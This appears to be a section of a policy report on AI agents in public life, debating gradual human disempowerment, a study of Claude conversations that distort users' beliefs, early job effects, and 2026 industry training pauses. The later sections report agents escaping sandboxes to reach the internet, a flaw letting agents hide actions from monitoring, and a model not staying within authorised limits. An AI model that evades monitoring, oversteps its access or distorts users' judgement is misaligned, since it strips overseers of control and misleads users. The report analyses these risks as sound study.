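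The first of these delays lasts 16 months. By contrast, the top place on one index of leading AI models changed hands in about three weeks in September 2026. New models often bring only small improvements, so the length of the tasks that agents can finish is a better measure of progress. If that length keeps doubling about every 3.6 months, it will grow more than twentyfold during those 16 months. By the time the duties apply, agencies will also have bought systems and reorganised their offices around them, which will make mistakes more expensive to undo.

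A new model does not always need a new law, so the comparison can be misleading. Robodebt broke laws that already existed, and getting the government to obey them took four years. A law that forbids an agency to collect money people do not owe applies whether the agency uses a clerk, a formula or an AI agent.

Laws that describe a particular technology are more likely to become outdated than laws that set out a general duty. California's Bot Act of 2019, for example, requires automated online accounts to disclose that they are bots if they try to influence people about politics, but it may not cover a letter that software writes and sends in a resident's name. Slow legislatures may therefore be a bigger problem than slow courts and inspectors when a law names a technology, but a smaller one when it sets out a general duty.

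### Agents that help people hold governments to account

Agents could also make oversight easier. A tenant's agent could find an overcharge in his bill, and the student's agent could have found the averaging error and drafted her appeal. Rystrøm and colleagues expect agents to help people with complicated applications for public services, but warn that the extra requests could overwhelm the offices that handle them.

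Elected representatives could gain even more, because a small committee has to supervise departments with thousands of staff. In the Robodebt case, an agent could have checked a sample of debt notices and found that many assumed the same income in every fortnight. That would have exposed the error without waiting for someone to sue, provided the committee could get the records. An agent could also sort 20,000 public comments by argument, so that officials read each distinct point once. However, it might drop an unusual complaint or merge it with a common one. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing the groups, so that people can check where their comment went.

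AI might help people deliberate as well as complain. In one chapter of the handbook introduced by *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026), Sharoff suggests that AI could put official language into plain words and help people turn their everyday experience into a clear argument. This could help residents who now stay silent because they lack the vocabulary that others have.

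Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues favour online platforms where participants vote on short statements instead of submitting long texts. Software groups people by how they voted and highlights statements that different groups support, so posting the same view thousands of times brings little benefit. They also recommend panels of randomly selected citizens, which outsiders cannot join by creating thousands of fake identities. Online platforms would still need a way to confirm that each participant is a real person.

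These uses help people take part, but having an agent take part in their place is more doubtful. Someone who attends a meeting about a new road may change her mind after hearing from a neighbour who would lose his garden. If she sends an agent to repeat her opinion, he has no chance to persuade her. People who lose a vote also need to understand how the other side won, which is easier with a show of hands than with a negotiation between thousands of agents.

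### AI representatives at machine speed

Some researchers want AI agents to represent citizens in government. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) imagine a powerful company whose AI obtains permits for a construction project so quickly that the residents the project will displace have no time to respond. The researchers suggest that AI representatives, guided by a detailed model of what residents value, could negotiate limits on the project in real time. They worry that countries relying only on human decision-making would miss many of AI's benefits and struggle to compete.

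The simplest AI representative would predict residents' votes from their past preferences. Edelman and colleagues say this is not enough, because such a representative is not accountable and residents may change their minds when circumstances change. They want representatives to work from people's reasons and to give justifications that others can check.

One method asks people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice, and then which of two values is wiser in a particular situation. When researchers tried it on questions such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, 89% of participants agreed that the process and result were fair, even if their own value did not win. That is encouraging, but the participants were only deciding how a chatbot should talk, and people might be less willing to call a process fair if it led to them losing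 their homes.

A more basic objection is that predicting that someone would agree, however accurately, is not the same as getting her consent. A shop may correctly predict that the homeowner would buy a new boiler, but it still can't charge her card until she says yes.

Elected politicians make decisions without asking voters about each one, but voters have consented to this in a limited sense, because they chose those politicians and can remove them. An AI representative could have a similar mandate if voters elected it for a fixed term and a court could overturn its decisions. But the more decisions it makes, the less voters can know about each one. If it judges the majority's view correctly 95% of the time and makes 1,000 decisions a day, about 50 a day will go against what most people want, and nobody will have an easy way to find out which.

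The construction project also doesn't need a representative that works at machine speed, because the company cannot build until a public authority grants the permit. The authority can insist on 60 days for objections, however quickly the company's agent fills in the forms. The case for fast action is stronger when the government can't set the pace, as in a cyberattack. Even then, legislators could limit an agent to pausing activity, as an exchange does when it halts trading, and leave people to decide what happens next.

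## Would people be worse off if most decisions were delegated?

Delegation can make someone richer and healthier but leave her with less say over her own life. Suppose a pensioner lets AI agents run her savings and medical care. After five years, her income has risen from £20,000 to £26,000 and she spends fewer nights in hospital. But she no longer knows what she owns or why she takes four of her pills, and her bank and clinic now deal only with customers' agents. She is better off in income and health but has lost agency, which here means being able to understand one's situation, decide by one's own values and change the result.

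A neighbour who insists on handling everything himself may keep his agency but make poor investments and miss a diagnosis. Many people would prefer the pensioner's position, at least if they could count on it lasting, but the gradual disempowerment argument gives reasons to think it would not.

### The argument, premise by premise

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the argument to the economy, culture and the state. It has six steps:

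1. These systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they can't run without people's work and thinking.
3. If AI does that work and thinking, people lose much of their influence over the systems.
4. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI could make them better at it.
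5. A loss of influence in one system makes losses in the others more likely.
6. If the losses go far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may not even be able to feed themselves.

In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI takes over their work, wages shrink, and so does the spending that gives companies a reason to produce food and houses. Governments would also lose a reason to look after people, as in the intelligence curse. Kulveit told CBS News, for *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, that states that don't need their citizens are "less likely to be democratic".

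Culture has similarly depended on people, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can write, spread and respond to ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without any healthy human followers.

This outcome could happen even if nobody wants it. CBS News gives the example of a hammer manufacturer who likes his staff but must replace them or go out of business, because a competitor makes cheaper hammers with robots. The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving until it can do nearly all such work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies this assumption in several similar scenarios.

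The fifth step, mutual reinforcement, determines how far a loss would spread. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each point lost in one system leads to a further loss of *k* points elsewhere. The losses then add up to

total loss = 10 × (1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = 10 / (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is between −1 and 1. If *k* is 0.5, people lose 20 points in total, and if it is 0.9, they lose 100. But *k* could also be negative, because voters who lose their jobs may demand stronger protection. If it is −0.5, the total loss is less than 7 points.

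Nobody has measured *k*. Kulveit and colleagues think it is positive, because influence can pass between systems whether or not it helps people. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their money to sway both governments and public attitudes. The researchers add that a remedy in one system can create a weakness in another. If the state supports everyone who loses a job, it protects their income but also gains power over them.

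The argument depends most on its third step, because if votes and property rights kept working after institutions stopped needing people's labour, people could use them to repair most of the other damage. Kulveit and colleagues think states serve their citizens mainly because they depend on them, but admit that this is hard to see because no society has done without human labour. Oil states, the nearest comparison, don't settle the question. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil revenue, but oil replaces only taxpayers, whereas AI might also replace soldiers and officials.

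### Would people still own the economy?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, Tom Davidson replies to each part of the argument. He accepts that human wages could disappear but argues that humanity would still have an income. Factories and data centres now have human owners, who would receive all the income if AI systems earned no wages. If AI systems did earn wages, companies could quickly make more systems, and competition would push their pay down to little more than their running costs. If their pay somehow stayed high, governments could tax more than half of it and give the money to people.

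Davidson also doubts that competition would lead to AI systems owning property. An investor can let an AI system make as much money as possible without ever consulting her, and still keep the profits.

He agrees that all this points to a strong concentration of wealth. The pensioner has savings, but a tenant who owns nothing would depend on whatever the government gave him. Davidson suggests that the state could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest and let them spend only the returns. A person who received £400,000 and earned 5% a year would have £20,000 a year to spend without needing a new grant.

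Kulveit replied in the discussion of Davidson's post that property and taxes both depend on the state, so people would rely on it even more than they do now. Workers who lose their savings today can still earn a living. People living off a fund would not have that fallback, so a government that wanted to take the fund would have far more power over them. Money collected in someone's name may also do little for that person. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends the revenue.

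Existing owners could lose their position too. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which had great wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Ordinary savers may find it hard to invest in new sources of wealth. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic.

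Davidson's objection works well against the claim that humanity as a whole would become poor. But it doesn't show that most people would have a secure income, because their income would depend on laws that a government could change.

### Who would decide what people want?

Davidson accepts that culture could become more dangerous once it no longer has to keep people alive and productive, but he expects human demand to limit the danger. AI may write most of the songs and news, but people will still choose what to read and listen to. Those who fall for addictive or manipulative content will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are doing well.

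Kulveit objects that this treats people's wants as fixed, whereas culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture can therefore influence the demand that is supposed to keep that culture in check. He also argues that influence doesn't require wealth, since anonymous accounts run by people with very little money already affect what some of the world's richest people think.

Davidson replies that people will own the AI systems that produce culture. That is some protection, but a company that earns money from attention may care little whether its audience flourishes. Another participant suggested, more hopefully, that good content could become so cheap that even a small budget can compete. If groups that favour human control paid for only 1% of what AI produced, they might still make something as engaging as the other 99%.

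### Would leaders see it coming?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a state in which elections continue but matter less and less. Its politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. Its police can use AI to predict protests and stop them early. Crime may fall and public services may improve while citizens lose the means to change anything.

Davidson agrees that ordinary citizens could lose influence this way, but doubts that their leaders would. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies. If they had truthful, well-aligned AI, it would warn them that they were about to lose power, and they would have strong reason to cooperate to prevent it. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so anyone who broke an agreement would risk retaliation.

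Kulveit thinks this overstates how much leaders control. A government's AI would serve the government as an institution, and the person at the top might end up approving whatever it proposed. He points to the British monarchy, where much still happens in the king's name although the king no longer decides it. An AI that served a president personally instead would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which other officials and the public would resist.

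The monarchy is a weak example of a quiet loss of power. As another participant objected, Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to their predecessors. Davidson also asks why officials wouldn't notice their AI ignoring them and change its goals.

Another of the paper's authors answers that leaders might notice and go along with it anyway. A ruler might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. If enough rulers made that bargain, those who refused could fall behind.

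### Is gradual disempowerment a separate danger?

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of the argument mostly describe either misalignment or power concentration. AI systems that pursue their own goals are misaligned, and if they obey instead, their owners and a few leaders stay in charge while everyone else loses influence, which is power concentration. He thinks everyone could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses that this is about a tenth as likely as either a misalignment catastrophe or a power concentration catastrophe.

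Part of the disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit thinks everyone could lose influence to AI that does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well. He agrees that the danger would disappear if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity would want after careful reflection. But that standard is far more demanding, and testing whether a model meets it is much harder than testing whether it follows instructions.

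Davidson's conclusion seems right about humanity as a whole, since the paper doesn't explain in much detail how the most powerful people would lose control of obedient machines. But it is less reassuring for everyone else, because a tenant with no savings is in much the same position whether a thousand people still have power or nobody does.

Davidson then tries to make the best case for the paper with a scenario in which about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and gives them an advantage over others, so truthful AI sells badly and some companies stop offering it. Many people come to believe that it is fine for AI to pursue its own aims. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AI systems that give the user less than 1% of what they produce and use the rest for themselves.

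Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. AI would have to be truthful in work that people can check, and this might make it truthful elsewhere too. One part of his story can be tested now: whether people like AI that distorts their judgement.

### When AI distorts beliefs, values or actions

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give a user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the AI's, or lead the user to act against their own values. One Claude model removed conversations where these effects were hardly possible, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the potential for these effects in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

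The table combines their results with the rates in Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the AI could distort | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Users' ratings after such signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that relatives are secretly following the user | 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 | Above average |
| Value judgements | Claude declares her partner "toxic" and says she must leave | 1 in 2,100 | None found in the main sample | Below average |
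| Actions | Claude writes a personal message that she sends unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 5,600 | Below average |

The signs included users saying they had sent Claude's message and regretted it. Sharma and colleagues looked for such signs in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential, so the figure for actions can be slightly higher than the severe rate.

Even at these low rates, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% in software development.

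People asked Claude what to say or whether they were in the wrong, and mostly accepted the answer. Claude usually did not push them into giving up their judgement, so they seem to have handed over control mostly by choice.

Sharma and colleagues also analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgements or sent words it had written, but users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably.

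This supports part of Davidson's scenario. Customers can punish a product that leads them to send a message they regret, but they are unlikely to complain about a false belief they still hold. However, the ratings don't prove that companies will train AI to distort people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers to each prompt barely changed the share of disempowering answers.

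The study mainly measures the potential for harm, and it can't track users across conversations. An AI model did the rating, and its ratings were within one level of a person's in more than 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale one level can be the difference between moderate and severe. The study also didn't compare AI advice with human advice, and friends sometimes confirm unfounded suspicions or write someone's break-up message too.

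The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. People may have been relying on Claude more, or different people may have been leaving ratings. The study is not an independent check on Anthropic or on the theory in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because Anthropic employs some of the researchers and two others, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, helped write that paper. It also covers chats, in which users still had to send any drafted messages themselves. An agent with access to their email could send the messages for them, and no comparable study seems to have measured how that affects people's judgement.

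### Have young workers started to lose out?

The argument's third step also requires AI to replace a large part of people's work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for early signs of this in US payroll records from ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

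Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups therefore fell by 19% relative to their peers in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 is about 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

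Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it to support their own work. Older workers had no comparable gap, and base pay changed little.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reviews studies with different findings in *What is really happening to jobs?* Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among those least exposed. A large Danish study found that AI changed what workers did, but not their employment, hours or earnings. Employment at US firms that bought AI grew by 10% over the next two years, though firms already expanding may be more likely to buy it.

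Other studies accept that young people found it harder to get work but suggest different causes. Two found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the US central bank started raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Some technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made it harder to train beginners.

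Higher interest rates could plausibly explain the early decline, but they don't easily explain why the gap kept widening until mid-2026, long after rates had peaked. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and accounted for remote work. But it shrank when they adjusted for education and was smaller in national surveys, and some differences predated ChatGPT. The researchers do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

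The results conflict less than they seem to. If young people in exposed jobs made up 3% of the workforce, a 19% shortfall among them would reduce total employment by about 0.6%. AI may therefore have made it harder for some people to start a career without much affecting the labour market as a whole.

Strong employment today doesn't rule out large job losses later. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. This is a reason for caution, but it is also a weakness in their argument, because current data can't easily refute it. They suggest tracking measures that should change earlier, such as AI's share of national income and the share of major company decisions that AI makes.

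### Can people be better off with less say?

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for cases where people stay prosperous but lose influence. Suppose people now receive all of an economy's income, £100 billion a year. If the economy grows tenfold and their share falls to 20%, they will receive £200 billion, twice as much as before, but AI systems will direct the other 80% of spending. If a few human owners received that 80% instead, the calculation would be the same for everyone else.

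Economic growth would protect people against some losses better than others. They could afford more medicine and entertainment, because producers can make more of both. But if their income doubled while the economy and the price of land grew tenfold, they could buy only a fifth as much land as before. When people compete with AI systems for something scarce, losing relative influence can therefore leave them with less of it than before.

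Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to truly aligned AI could be a grave mistake. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that AI's better decisions could give them more of what they want. He compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. The comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because a ten-year-old grows up and takes over from her parents, while people who delegate to AI might never get control back.

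His broader point is still sound, because delegation doesn't always reduce agency. Sharma and colleagues note that someone who uses satellite navigation instead of the stars has lost a skill but not necessarily any power over her life. The pensioner would keep most of her agency if she could ask for an explanation she understood, set the aims and change agents. Her greatest loss of agency comes from her bank and clinic refusing to deal with her except through an agent.

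Losing agency can also put income and health at risk later. Suppose delegation makes people 20% better off in a year when it works and 50% worse off in a year when it goes wrong, and it has a 1% chance of going wrong each year. If people can take back control and fix the problem within a year, they are about 19% better off on average. If they can't, the harm is permanent and has about a 40% chance of starting by year 50. In that year, they would be about 8% worse off on average than if they had never delegated.

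## Will institutions respond in time?

Handing decisions to AI agents is much less risky if companies, governments and voters notice problems and take back control while they still can. Some researchers expect them to, because societies have usually had decades to adapt to a powerful technology. Others think every institution has a good reason to wait, and that by the time the harm is obvious, too few people will know how to manage without the agents.

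### The case that there is time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for optimism in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They argue that it may transform society, but that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

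Their first reason is that adoption is slow. A company can release a better model overnight, but others then have to build products on it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric power. The large gains took about 40 years, because owners had to rearrange factories around production lines and change how they hired and trained people.

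Safety concerns slow adoption further. A sepsis detection tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also separate what an AI system can do from the power an organisation gives it. However capable the housing company's agent becomes, the company can refuse it access to the bank account. People don't need to match a system's intelligence to set such limits. For the few jobs that need superhuman speed, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools and people stay in charge of the overall system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect controlling AI to become a growing share of human work, mainly because badly controlled agents make too many mistakes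 to make business sense.

Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think competition always rewards recklessness. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once cut corners on safety because other people bore the consequences, until regulation made the companies bear them. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They leave military AI out of their analysis and accept that social media turned out differently.

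The claim that organisations decide how much power agents get looks weaker after 2026. OpenAI never gave its agents access to Hugging Face, but they got in. A supplier can also change how much power its customers' agents get by default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. Customers can switch it off, but they have to notice the change and care enough to do so.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against her own interests, a prediction that can be partly tested. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did. This counts somewhat against the prediction but doesn't refute it, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted tests with small donations, which people often make willingly.

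### What they have said since

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, opposes measures such as restricting which models companies can release and wants governments to make society more resilient instead. But it also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, so its remedy depends on governments that have been slow to act.

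Narayanan gave a fuller update in a July talk, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He thinks the framework still fits the evidence and will continue to "unless and until" something breaks the pattern of past technologies, such as AI that improves itself. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability, which includes whether an agent succeeds every time on the same task and whether people can recover from its failures, rose by only five or ten percentage points. He says that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without people.

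His condition matters because several AI companies are trying to build self-improving AI. Narayanan replies that even self-improving AI would not make everyone's work obsolete at once, since a new medicine, for example, would still need clinical trials that can take 10 to 15 years. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor also list an August 2026 essay that argues from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two case studies are weak evidence, especially in a field that changes within months.

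### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment count only feedback that makes the risk worse. They include people losing their jobs and then their political influence, but leave out most of what people would do about it, such as strike, riot or vote for regulation. He is in effect saying that *k*, in the formula for how losses spread from one system to another, could be small or negative.

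He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters, who went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Many of the jobs now at risk belong to skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to respond differently, which would make a loss of influence everywhere at once less likely. Fear of a future AI could even provoke enough resistance to prevent it from arriving.

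Not all of Jedlička's examples support his argument. He acknowledges that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and that a government that suppresses a revolt can end up stronger. Kulveit and colleagues do mention revolt, but assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Strikes also work only while the employer needs the strikers. Screenwriters could hold up productions because studios still needed their scripts, but clerks have little leverage once an agent does their work. Protest is therefore likely to work better early on than later.

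In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson gives a different reason for calm, which is that a slow loss of influence would give people time to study it and to use better AI to help them respond. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, might be too far advanced to stop by the time people recognised it, and powerful opponents would resist any response. He concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

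Whether it can wait depends on what disappears in the meantime. Suppose the housing company gives the work of 20 experienced clerks to agents and moves the clerks to other jobs, and each year a quarter of the remaining clerks leave the company. About 11 are left after two years, and fewer than five after five years. If the company needs five of them to train a new team, it has just under five years to discover that the agents were a mistake. A warning in year six would come too late, even though the clerks left gradually.

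### Why everyone might wait

Each step toward dependence can make sense to whoever takes it, as it does for the hammer manufacturer who must replace his staff or go out of business. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the same problem among AI companies. Each company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone could lose years of work without making the world any safer. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, says he thinks slowing down would probably be good if it were possible, but that development will stay extremely fast without a coordinated global slowdown.

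The United States might be able to slow down all its AI companies through regulation without losing its lead over China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow closely after US ones. If US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have fewer new models and methods to learn from. But a US company that slowed down alone could still fall behind its American rivals.

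Reversing a decision also gets more expensive. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the 11 months to August 2026, much of it committed years ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of electricity supports this point as well as their own. Slow adoption leaves time to think beforehand, but a factory owner who had spent years rebuilding around electric motors could not easily go back to steam.

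The institutions that are supposed to respond may also be changing. Governments regulate AI companies but depend on them for services and sometimes for investment and taxes. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how officials could lose the ability to take decisions back from AI. In this scenario, repeated crises use up the people and money needed for long-term planning, AI takes over more decisions because people seem slow, and eventually nobody has the expertise to challenge it. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 if people have formal ways to contest decisions. The mechanism is plausible, but the dates depend on the model's assumptions and are not a forecast.

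Kulveit replies that optimists keep assigning the problem to someone else. An economist may say that if people lose their wages, the state will redistribute income. If the state then needs its citizens less, people say that democratic values will restrain it. If AI is changing those values, they look to the economy or the government for a solution. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but none helps if all these systems weaken together.

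Some AI researchers leave the problem to a future aligned AI. Kulveit answers that companies and governments will build that AI, and that weaker AI will have changed their incentives by then. This is a good objection to any plan that relies on one institution and takes the others for granted. But it doesn't show that every defence will fail, and people who disagree with the argument are not necessarily avoiding it.

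### How quickly are companies adopting AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey which found that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. More recently, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). At that rate, it would take nearly five more years for half of firms to use it.

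Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their operating profit stayed at 37%. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, because buying agents is easier than reorganising a company to benefit from them.

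None of these figures measures how much authority agents have. A firm that lets a single agent make all its payments may be giving away much more control than one with a chatbot in every office. Low profits are also weak evidence that companies have kept control, because a company can become dependent on an agent before it makes any money from it.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies both loosened and tightened their own restraints during the year. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the pessimists predict, because the company made its caution depend on its competitive position.

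After the Hugging Face breach, companies began to slow down. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a motor race in which everyone slows behind a safety car, although no formal agreement required the companies to slow down.

In September, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its most advanced models more slowly. He promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic that its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment. Some employees were more alarmed. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%.

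OpenAI stopped training its most capable models later that month, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

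The public got the details three weeks after the restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

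OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By early December there was a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi found more intelligent but worse in many practical ways.

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

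Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that it would last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress on security. Dozens of engineers moved to work on safety and related problems, while smaller-scale research continued.

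Amodei also asked for a federal law because he thinks voluntary steps are not enough. UA.News' *Шість тижнів паузи й «стеля» для надрозуму* (2026), the Ukrainian version of the article, adds that he wants the law to restrain AI systems that build their own successors without people. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI could surpass human intelligence.

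Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business newspaper, argues that slowing down could please Anthropic's shareholders. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Only 27% of that went on running models for paying customers, and the other $6.5 billion or so went on training, research, free users and other costs. If the article is right, slowing down doesn't always hurt a company, and Anthropic's delay is weaker evidence that it would accept a loss for the sake of safety.

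### What each side can claim

Optimists can point out that companies gave up training time and a planned release within months of a serious incident. They found and repaired flaws during the pauses, much as Davidson would predict. Anthropic also delayed without a new incident. The heads of two leading companies publicly favoured a slower pace.

Pessimists can answer that each company chose when to stop, how long to wait and what counted as fixed. The pauses were also short given how fast agents are improving. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, 11 days is about a tenth of a doubling and six weeks is a little over a third. No rival had to stop at the same time, and the accord gives nobody the power to require it.

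The record supports the optimists on sudden, visible failures. It offers much less evidence about control that people give away slowly, because agents that do their jobs don't alert anyone to a problem. OpenAI stopped training after a model reached the internet, but a housing company whose staff gradually forget how to sort repairs has no comparable event to prompt it to stop. The pauses also offer little evidence about Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim, which concerns organisations that use AI, because the companies that paused were the ones that build it.

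### What would tell the two views apart

Several things that outsiders could observe over the next few years would count for one view and against the other.

| What to watch | If institutions are keeping up | If they are falling behind |
|---|---|---|
| When firms give agents more authority | After tests show that the agents make few serious mistakes | Whenever a rival or supplier does it first |
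| Trial periods without agents | Staff can still do the work, at a similar cost each year | The cost rises each year, or firms stop holding trials |
| A rival's release during a pause | The company keeps to its pause | The company starts again early |
| The decision to restart training | Outsiders check the repairs first and can refuse | The company decides alone |
| Strikes and protests in heavily automated work | They still win changes | Employers and officials can ignore them |
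| Time that organisations take to rebuild around agents | Decades | A few years |

Anthropic plans to restart training in January, which will be an early but ambiguous test. If it starts on time, the company may have met its own standard or may have lost patience. It would be more informative if Anthropic postponed training again while a competitor moved ahead, or if the outside evaluators could say publicly whether the safety work was finished.

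Trials without agents would reveal more about gradual dependence, and companies can run them without waiting for a law or a rival. The housing company could have staff sort repair requests by hand for one week every year and record how long the work took and how many urgent cases they missed. If the work took 400 hours the first year and 800 the third, the director would know that the company was losing the ability to manage without its agent, while some of the clerks who could teach the others still worked there.

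## Which safeguards keep agents' actions correctable?

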